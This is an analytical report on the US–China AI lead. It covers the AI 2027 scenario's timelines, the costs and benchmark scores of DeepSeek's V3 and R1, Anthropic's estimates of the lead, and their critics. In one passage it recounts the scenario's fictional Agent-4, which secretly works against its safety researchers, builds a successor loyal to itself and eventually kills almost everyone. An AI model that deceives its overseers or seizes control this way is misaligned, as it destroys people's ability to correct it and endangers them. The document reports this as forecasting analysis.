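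In AI 2027's entry for mid-2026, Chinese-made chips are about three years behind and China has only 12% of the world's computing power for AI, but DeepCent's models are just six months behind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues explain in a note that they count from when a company has a model, which may be months before its release. scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 in July 2026 was four to five months, based on released models, which is close to the scenario's six months.

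DeepCent is losing ground before the theft, because OpenBrain's better models speed up its research. Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. China uses an insider's access to copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. DeepCent still has only half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over a mixture of chips that don't work well together. It needs about a month to run the stolen model almost as efficiently as OpenBrain does, and by then OpenBrain has created Agent-3.

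*Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by Alexander, describes the result of the theft as "near-parity". DeepCent's lag falls from six months to two, so the theft gained it at least four months if nothing else closed the gap, and probably more because the gap had been widening. China can't repeat the theft because OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections and, in August, the American government catches the last Chinese spy. DeepCent must then train its own models, and in the race ending it soon falls a month further behind.

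In AI 2027, a two-month lead in August 2027 is a larger lead in ability than a six-month lead in 2026. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone, so a six-month lead equals nine months of research without AI. In June 2027 the research is 10 times as fast as it would be without AI, and in August it is 25 times as fast, so a two-month lead equals roughly 20 to 50 months.

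The two-month lag measures how much earlier OpenBrain had reached the level DeepCent was at in August. DeepCent was then moving at about half of OpenBrain's pace, so it would need about four months to cover what OpenBrain had done in two, unless it sped up.

### How the two endings use the lead

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. They want to stop using it and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. Others at the company answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then branches depending on how a committee of company and government representatives votes.

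In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, now afraid of both American power and uncontrolled AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that the country shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees. The Americans, who had thought a two-month lead too short to risk, now consider three months too valuable to give up. They never use any of the lead for safety, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

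In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December the American lead is gone.

Replacing its best model with the weaker Safer-1 uses up more of OpenBrain's lead than the simple formula for a delay would suggest, because the formula assumes that the leader keeps its best model while it waits. DeepCent now only has to match Safer-1 to draw level. OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, doesn't match the October version of Agent-4 until January 2028. The detour therefore takes about three months, which is longer than the lead that was supposed to allow for it.

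OpenBrain recovers because the United States has far more chips. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while China has about 10%. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI makes research 200 times as fast, and DeepCent's makes it 150 times as fast.

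In this ending, OpenBrain's lead in models is too short, but a lead in chips makes up for it. OpenBrain doesn't use its new lead for more safety work. When it builds a superintelligence in April, some of its staff beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. The ending is happy for most people because the new training methods happen to work.

In the story, American cyberattacks after the theft do DeepCent no serious damage, because its main data centre is cut off from outside networks. Later attacks slow it down but don't stop it. By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, China is preparing to invade Taiwan. It also fears that OpenBrain's advantage in chips will make the American lead permanent, and it considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Kokotajlo and his colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* here and agree with Hendrycks that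 a growing lead is dangerous, but in their story hacking alone can't hold a rival back. If they are right, deterrence depends on a believable threat to bomb data centres.

### If the lead were half as long

The lead in chips would be one generation, or a little over two years, instead of the two generations set as the goal. The commission would presumably respond with stricter limits on tools and more factories in the United States. Sullivan's goal would stay the same, since he wanted the largest possible lead. The 2024 memorandum and the Action Plan would both call for more chips, more electricity and more protection against spies, and the Action Plan would also call for fewer regulations. The government plans all treat a shorter lead as a reason to speed up, and none specifies how short the lead must be before the United States should seek an agreement with China instead.

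*America's Superintelligence Project* would give security even higher priority. In *AI 2027*, one theft shortens the American lead by at least four months, so a similar theft could erase a lead of three or four months overnight.

The plan in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* would change the least if the American lead were smaller. A closer rival could sabotage an American project just as easily, but might feel less pressure to do so because it would be less afraid of falling behind for good. The United States would still need to make its threats believable and to know what was happening in Chinese data centres. It would need that information more urgently because China would be closer to its own bid for superintelligence.

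Halving the lead in *AI 2027* would leave OpenBrain one month ahead at the October vote. If one of the six members who vote to slow down became worried enough about China to switch sides, the committee would be tied. A slowdown would also leave OpenBrain behind DeepCent for a while instead of level with it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't endorse everything in either ending, but they think slowing down is the better choice. To slow down with only a one-month lead, the United States would need to pool American computing power and start talks with China before the first warning signs appeared.

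## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 and the gap at the start of 2025

In the months between *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released two models that convinced many people that the American lead was almost gone. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, answers questions directly. DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025 and is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek described how it had trained both models and published their weights, so outsiders could run and test them.

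### What V3 cost

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only some of its parameters, 37 billion, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Training and running it therefore takes much less computation than its full size suggests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with American export controls. It is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

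The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to the famous figure of $5.576 million. About 96% of the chip-hours went into the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

The figure is a notional rent for chips, so it leaves out salaries. It also leaves out all earlier research and all test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The last stage of V3's training took only 5,000 chip-hours, but it used data from an internal version of R1 that DeepSeek had trained separately. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If DeepSeek worked the same way, developing V3 cost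 at least several times the stated amount.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, which is V3 after the first stage of training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This first produced an experimental model called R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check, and gave it no examples of human reasoning. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem and received a reward for each correct one, plus an equally weighted reward for using the required format.

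The training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns one point, ignoring the reward for layout. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek's early attempts with much smaller models failed for a related reason. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive but not more accurate.

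R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. But its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the base model on all of them. It then applied a second round of reinforcement learning.

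In a later version of the paper, DeepSeek said this work, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours and put the cost at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. These figures don't include the base model or earlier experiments with a smaller model.

### The American models they matched

DeepSeek's own comparison gives these scores, in percent:

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | V3 | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
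|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on every test here except factual recall, and had a mixed record against Claude. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it on the other three tests. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested slightly differently.

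The 2024 AIME took place before July 2024, when V3's training data ends. DeepSeek removed text that matched the test questions, but acknowledges that its filter can't catch paraphrases. It therefore tested the models on a 2025 AIME paper, which was new to all of them. R1 still scored close to o1, averaging 11.3 of 15 questions to o1's 12.0. V3 averaged 3.3, against 2.0 for GPT-4o. Its advantage over GPT-4o shrank from 30 percentage points to 9, which suggests that the 2024 score overstated V3's ability, although a single 15-question paper is weak evidence.

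The release dates give a lag for each pair:

| DeepSeek model | American model | American release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7.5 months |
| V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 20 June 2024 | 6 months |
| V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 22 October 2024 | 2 months |
| R1 | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 4 months |
| R1 | o1 | 5 December 2024 | 1.5 months |

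The best single estimate of V3's gap is about six months. V3 was better than GPT-4o overall, so 7.5 months is too long. It hadn't fully caught up with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so two months is too short. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, found that V3 was level with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its general autonomy tasks and below both the second version and o1 (*DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025).

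R1 was three to four months behind the American frontier. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found it slightly better than o1-preview on the same kind of tasks, and roughly level with the frontier of September 2024. Epoch AI later scored R1 at 139.3 on the ECI, between o1-preview at 135.3 and o1 at 142.3. On a straight line between the two OpenAI models' scores, plotted by release date, R1's score falls at the end of October 2024, a little under three months before R1 came out.

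The ECI is less useful for V3, because Epoch AI gives the December model and an improved version from March 2025 a single score of 136.5. That score would put V3 slightly ahead of o1-preview, with a lag of less than four months, about the same as R1's. METR tested V3 before the March version existed, so its result is a better guide to the original model.

### Why R1 was closer than V3

American companies had been improving large base models for years, and GPT-4 had been out since March 2023. To match them, DeepSeek had to build a similarly capable base model, which took a long series of improvements and a training run of nearly two months. Reasoning models had been public for only four months when R1 came out. OpenAI had not had long to scale up the training they used, so a rival with a good base model could get much of the benefit with a little extra computing power.

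Epoch AI notes that several developers besides DeepSeek followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. OpenAI had published little about its method, but competitors could see from o1 that the approach worked and was worth their effort.

An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that DeepSeek didn't need o1's answers to reproduce the basic effect. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, a month before o1-preview. The resulting model scored 22% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own finished version. R1 may still have benefited from OpenAI's work, because DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add them deliberately.

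R1 improved most over V3 on tasks where a program can check an answer quickly. Its score on the AIME math exam rose from 39% to 80%, but its score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 42% to 49%. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take a long time to evaluate.

METR found R1 only marginally better than V3 on its tasks. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research and engineering, V3 was comparable to Claude 3 Opus, an American model released nearly ten months before it, and R1 was comparable to GPT-4o, an American model first released about eight months before it. Aschenbrenner's plan and *AI 2027* both depend on AI that can do AI research, and DeepSeek was much further behind in AI research than in competition mathematics.

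### The reaction

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that if a leading model could cost so little, AI companies would need far fewer chips. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Three days earlier, R1 was tied for first with o1 and an experimental Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from unnamed models. That ranking was adjusted for writing style.

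*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, an overview from February 2025, is typical of the first reaction. It repeats the claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models and describes R1 as comparable to o1. More than a year later, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still called R1's release the "defining punctuation event" of the period that began with o1.

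### Had the lead collapsed?

On the ECI, a broader measure, DeepSeek took almost six months to match OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek's updated R1, from 28 May 2025, at 141.8, within a point of o1. DeepSeek therefore did not stay about six weeks behind OpenAI, as it should have if the lead had really fallen that far.

METR reached a similar result in June 2025 with a different method. It estimated the length of software task that each model could complete with a 50% success rate, and found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to the frontier models of late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year.

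OpenAI also had a stronger model than o1 when R1 came out, so the comparison between R1 and o1 that alarmed investors did not include OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, and released it in April 2025 with an ECI score of 146.8. DeepSeek had also had an unreleased model, an internal R1 model that it used to train V3.

### Was it on trend?

Others thought DeepSeek's results were about what people should have expected. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 fitted the usual fall in training costs. This reading is right about V3's lag of six months, which is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for 2023 to 2025.

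A seven-month lag doesn't fit R1 as well. A Chinese model seven months behind in January 2025 would have matched the American models of June 2024, such as the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an ECI score of 130. R1 scored nine points higher. American models had improved sharply when companies began training them to reason, and DeepSeek made the same jump about four months later.

Whether V3's training cost was on trend depends on how much computing power Anthropic used for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V3's training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations and speculates that Sonnet's took 2.7 × 10²⁵, about eight times as many. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, six months should reduce the calculations needed by a factor of only 1.8. At the faster rates of 16- to 26-fold a year that some analysts estimate for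 followers, the factor would be four to five. V3 therefore looks more efficient than either trend predicts, but if Anthropic used half as much computing power as Epoch AI guesses, V3 would be roughly in line with the faster trend.

None of these estimates supports a fiftyfold saving. Epoch AI suggests a tenfold difference in training compute between R1 and o1, assuming OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. It considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

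The trend in base models seems to have held, while the new reasoning method brought DeepSeek closer for a few months. In September 2024, a developer planning to use its lead for safety work would have overestimated the time it had if it relied on an average lag of seven months. If OpenAI had stopped improving its models after o1-preview, DeepSeek would have passed it in about four months.

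## Amodei's two-year lead and Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the American lead in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that time to make sure its own AI systems are safe and still be ahead. Lawfare, which also carried the interview, dates it to 5 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

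Amodei's example assumes a two-year American lead, the largest he thought possible. In the interview he said that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible" and that the country should aim for two. He was not claiming that the United States already had such a lead, and days earlier he had put DeepSeek-V3 seven to ten months behind American models.

### Why export controls come first

Amodei expected that if the United States and China were level in AI, its great economic and military value would lead both to keep developing it unless they saw very strong evidence of danger. Opponents of American AI laws had warned that China would jump ahead if American developers slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He still wanted developers to be careful, so he needed a way for American developers to slow down without losing the lead.

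A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Amodei expected the United States to speed up somewhat, but a developer that moves faster has less time for safety. Export controls slow only the rival, so they widen the lead without reducing the time American developers have for safety. He called this approach his best guess and admitted that it "may be futile".

A six-month stop would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, as in Aschenbrenner's example, but it would have cut the seven-to-ten-month gap that Amodei had estimated to between one and four months. That is close to the evenly matched race he wanted to avoid, so his plan depends on controls that more than double the lead before anyone uses it to stop.

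It also depends on all the American developers stopping together. Amodei thought this was feasible because one law can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as well as Anthropic. He saw no such authority over two rival governments. He guessed that treaties might make AI 10% safer and wanted to pursue them, but he expected the two countries to race by default. He told people who wanted a pause that they should first find evidence of danger strong enough to convince both governments. By September 2026 he was calling for slower growth in AI capability, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

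The plan also depends on preventing China from stealing the leading models for two years, which Amodei considered "quite challenging" but possible. Anthropic was then at the second level of its own security scale, which he described as strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company. Only the fourth and fifth levels are meant to stop governments. He hoped that American counterintelligence would help, and that AI models would become good enough at cybersecurity to defend themselves.

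A lead built on chips might partly survive the theft of a model. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of his views, one objection was that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. The reply was that China probably wouldn't have enough computing power to run them on a competitive scale. Amodei thought a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would have a much harder time building the next one.

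Amodei didn't expect the lead to last. He accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought the critical years would end by 2030 at the latest. The United States would then use its lead to negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

### What Amodei concluded from DeepSeek

Amodei had argued for export controls in late January, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He considered V3 a more important achievement than R1 and praised its engineering. He thought it fair to say that DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

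Amodei measured the lag by training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before, a gap of about seven to ten months. The models were released only six months apart. He also wrote that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests and much better at real-world programming, so the full lag could have been longer than ten months.

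Amodei rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He guessed that costs fell fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about the amount he would expect from halving the training budget. Half of a quarter is an eighth, so V3 would have been on trend even if it had cost only an eighth as much as Sonnet.

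That calculation allows nearly a full year for the fall in cost, though Amodei put the two training runs only seven to ten months apart. Over that time the cost would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, so the expected saving would be 4.5-fold to 6.3-fold. At DeepSeek's stated cost of about $5.6 million, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet had cost $25 million to $35 million, which fits Amodei's description. His conclusion holds on his own figures, though Epoch AI's rough guess about Sonnet would put V3 somewhat ahead of the trend. The factor of two is the weakest number because it is his own judgement of a competitor's model.

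R1 impressed Amodei less because he thought it essentially reproduced OpenAI's o1. Companies were still spending so little on training models to reason that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this easy period for followers to end quickly as companies scaled up this training.

Amodei argued that cheaper training wouldn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. In his illustration, a $10 million model can do 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60%. If a new method halves these costs, the 60% model costs $50 million, but a company with $100 million still spends it all to get a better one. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, regardless of what DeepSeek had saved on V3.

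This is why Amodei thought DeepSeek made the controls more important. China had shown that it had the engineers, and American companies would certainly have the millions of chips, so the open question was whether China would get them too. If it did, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last.

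Amodei thought DeepSeek's success didn't show that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had not been short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American developer had. Some had not yet been banned by the United States, others had probably reached China before a ban, and some looked smuggled. He thought a company could hide $1 billion of chips but would find it hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

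In the interview, Amodei added the idea of using part of the lead for safety, which the essay doesn't mention. This is hard to reconcile with the hope of a lasting advantage. If AI is helping to build better AI, a developer that stops for six months gives up the growth that was supposed to make its lead last.

### From the Senate to the scenarios

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, repeated the company's case for controls to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He said that the United States led at the frontier, but not by how many months, and that Chinese labs were using distillation to stay "right on our heels". In his assessment, China was behind only in computing power and was far ahead in electricity, having added more than ten times as much generating capacity in 2024 as the United States had.

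Chhabra wanted America and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", the same words Sullivan had used about chips in 2022. Amodei's example set aside a quarter of the lead for safety. In the testimony, Chhabra supported testing models before release and publishing the results, but didn't propose that American developers use any of their lead for safety.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper dated 14 May, contains the company's first range for the future American lead. It says that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they act quickly against chip smuggling and distillation. This range is a possible outcome for 2028. For May 2026, Anthropic estimated only that American systems were "at least several months ahead", and it called such estimates uncertain.

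The gap of 12 to 24 months is forward-looking. In the paper's good scenario, American labs release much better models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

| | Good scenario | Bad scenario |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | Loopholes stay open and some controls loosen |
| Lead in models in 2028 | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
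| Chips | Chinese chipmakers stay years behind, and smuggling gets harder | Chinese labs buy, smuggle or rent American chips |
| Cyber operations | Democracies use AI to improve their defences | Chinese military hackers get into more infrastructure |
| World market | Chinese AI firms compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models spread, especially in poorer countries |

The introduction to Anthropic's paper describes a bad scenario in which Chinese firms catch up, "even overtaking America", but in the full version their models are still slightly worse, with a lag of a few months. Anthropic estimated about the same lag for May 2026, so the bad scenario roughly continues the present gap between American and Chinese models. China gains ground in this scenario because its economy and armed forces adopt AI faster.

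### How chips become months

Anthropic assumes that computing power determines who leads in AI models. More computing power lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, and this effect should grow as AI does more of the research. In its view, Chinese labs have stayed close because they have talented researchers and have found ways round their shortage of chips. They obtain American chips through smuggling or rent them in foreign data centres, and they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for training.

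Anthropic's examples of the first include federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to cover remote access too, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Anthropic expects stricter chip controls to hinder distillation as well, because a lab still needs a fair amount of computing power to train on what it has copied.

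The size of the chip advantage depends on what is counted. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably had about a hundred times as many made. Together these figures suggest a 400-fold advantage in production. The May paper cites an analysis in which Huawei's 2026 output has 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's, a 25-fold advantage for Nvidia. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. The elevenfold figure is the most relevant to the lead in models, because Chinese labs train on whatever chips they can get.

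Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but the elevenfold figure gives a similar answer when combined with Amodei's guess that training costs fall fourfold a year:

months of lead = 12 × log(11) / log(4) ≈ 21

That assumes China's computing power doesn't grow. If it triples every year, Chinese labs gain twelvefold a year in total, and the lead falls to just under 12 months. Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if costs fall for Chinese labs at the rate Amodei gave. But some analysts estimate that costs fall 16- to 26-fold a year for followers. At those rates, an elevenfold disadvantage in computing power gives the US a lead of only nine or ten months, even if China adds no chips.

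### Years ahead in chips, months ahead in models

In 2026 Amodei seemed to give very different accounts of how far behind China was. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, he criticised President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him more fully, as saying that America was "many years ahead of China in our ability to make chips". On the same day the head of Google DeepMind said that China's technology was only months behind (Bloomberg, *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool*, 2026).

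Anthropic then released Mythos Preview, but only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. It found almost 300 in the Firefox browser, while the previous model had found about 30. On 5 May Amodei said that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk': JPMorganChase's Jamie Dimon*. He added that the world had six to 12 months to fix the flaws Mythos had found, because "the Chinese models will catch up by that time", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

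These remarks are consistent, since the first is about making chips and the second is about models. A Chinese lab with access to American chips can be months behind in models even if Chinese factories are years behind in making chips. The American lead in chipmaking still depended on Taiwan, as Chhabra had acknowledged to the Senate.

Anthropic's executives agreed less closely about Mythos itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in April Jack Clark, a co-founder, expected Chinese open-weight models with the same abilities "in a year to a year-and-a-half", or between April and October 2027. Amodei's range runs from November 2026 to May 2027, which overlaps Clark's by only about a month. Clark's estimate may be later partly because he was talking about models anyone can download, which could come out after a Chinese lab's best private model.

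In July Chhabra put the average lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

| Date | Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | 7–10 months | V3's lag, by training date |
| February 2025 | ChinaTalk | 2 years | A supposed lead, and the most Amodei thought possible |
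| January 2026 | SiliconANGLE | Many years | Ability to make chips |
| April 2026 | Fortune | 12–18 months | Wait for Chinese open-weight models to match Mythos |
| 5 May 2026 | American Banker | 6–12 months | Chinese models' lag behind Anthropic |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months | Lead at that date |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic | 12–24 months | Lead possible by 2028 |
| July 2026 | Seth | 6–9 months | Average lead in models |
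| July 2026 | Seth | 12–18 months | Lead if China had not used distillation |

Amodei's estimates of the actual gap hardly changed between January 2025 and May 2026. He had expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. Anthropic believes it did, but the lead in models didn't grow with it. Anthropic blames smuggling and distillation. The same figures could also mean that good methods spread quickly and an advantage in chips matters less than he thought. One way to test these explanations would be to close the loopholes and see whether the gap widens.

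Amodei's May estimate also shows why his plan needs a law. If the next American company is about three months behind, a developer that paused on its own for six months would fall behind its American competitors before any Chinese lab caught up.

### The critics' case

Chinese state media accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made the charge in September, after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. China's government wants the controls lifted, so its media have their own reasons to attack him. But Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, because it competes with Chinese models that are often cheaper, and a crackdown on distillation would protect its main product.

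Chhabra answers that Anthropic has given up revenue. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. Amodei has publicly said the same, adding that no other frontier AI company had done this. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) also notes that Nvidia, whose sales to China he opposes, is a major investor in Anthropic. These are real costs, though the ban on Chinese customers also makes Claude harder to distil. Anthropic's estimate that America leads by six to nine months is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for 2023 to 2025, but its claim that distillation cut America's lead by about half has no comparable outside support.

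Some supporters of open models suspected a similar motive. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 they accused Anthropic of pushing the Trump administration to favour closed models, and that Amodei replied that he opposed chip sales to China, not open models. He had likewise called open weights mostly a "red herring" in 2025. But he had also said he wouldn't want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or open release, so he does oppose open models above some level of ability.

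A more serious objection is that export controls help cause the race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but doubts that Amodei's adversarial language leads to good outcomes. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that the world has more options than American or Chinese dominance.

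Amodei replies that the two countries will race anyway. Anthropic adds that China began its big chip programmes years before the controls. The controls therefore didn't start China's drive for its own chips, but they may still have made it more urgent. Anthropic's own good scenario includes increased Chinese state support for chipmaking.

Amodei also offered China some reassurance in 2025, suggesting that American companies could rent it time on their models for work such as cancer drugs and energy while refusing requests about weapons. Anthropic's later policy makes that offer hard to believe. Chhabra asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to every American developer's frontier models. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes how this looks from Beijing.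 She asks "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to chips.

Anthropic expects cooperation to be easiest when America is far ahead and so has more to bargain with. It also calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had argued a year earlier that a country heading for dominance gives its rivals a reason to sabotage it. Anthropic doesn't discuss that danger in its paper.

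Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities the lead should be in, how large it should be, how long it should last, and why models should matter more than factories, energy or alliances. Anthropic has answered part of this. It considers model ability the most important of four areas of competition, ahead of adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability, and its bad scenario shows a country gaining power with slightly worse models. It hasn't said how much of a 12-to-24-month lead it would give up for safety.

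Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If he is right, both Amodei's six months and the full two years would be far too short.

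## Qwen, Kimi and the measured lag of 2025

By the end of 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot had also passed the level of DeepSeek's R1, so DeepSeek was not an exception and American planners had at least three serious Chinese competitors to consider. Williams (2025), in *The best Chinese open-weight models*, credits R1's success with starting a "renaissance" in Chinese open-weight AI. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes a year that began with astonishment at DeepSeek and ended with Silicon Valley start-ups building on Qwen and other open Chinese models.

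### The main releases

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture of experts. It has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time. A much better reasoning version, Qwen3 Thinking, followed on 25 July. In September Alibaba added Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, but did not make it available for download.

Moonshot released Kimi K2, also with a trillion parameters, on 11 July. K2 answers without reasoning at length first. Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version that does reason first, on 6 November. DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August and V3.2 on 1 December.

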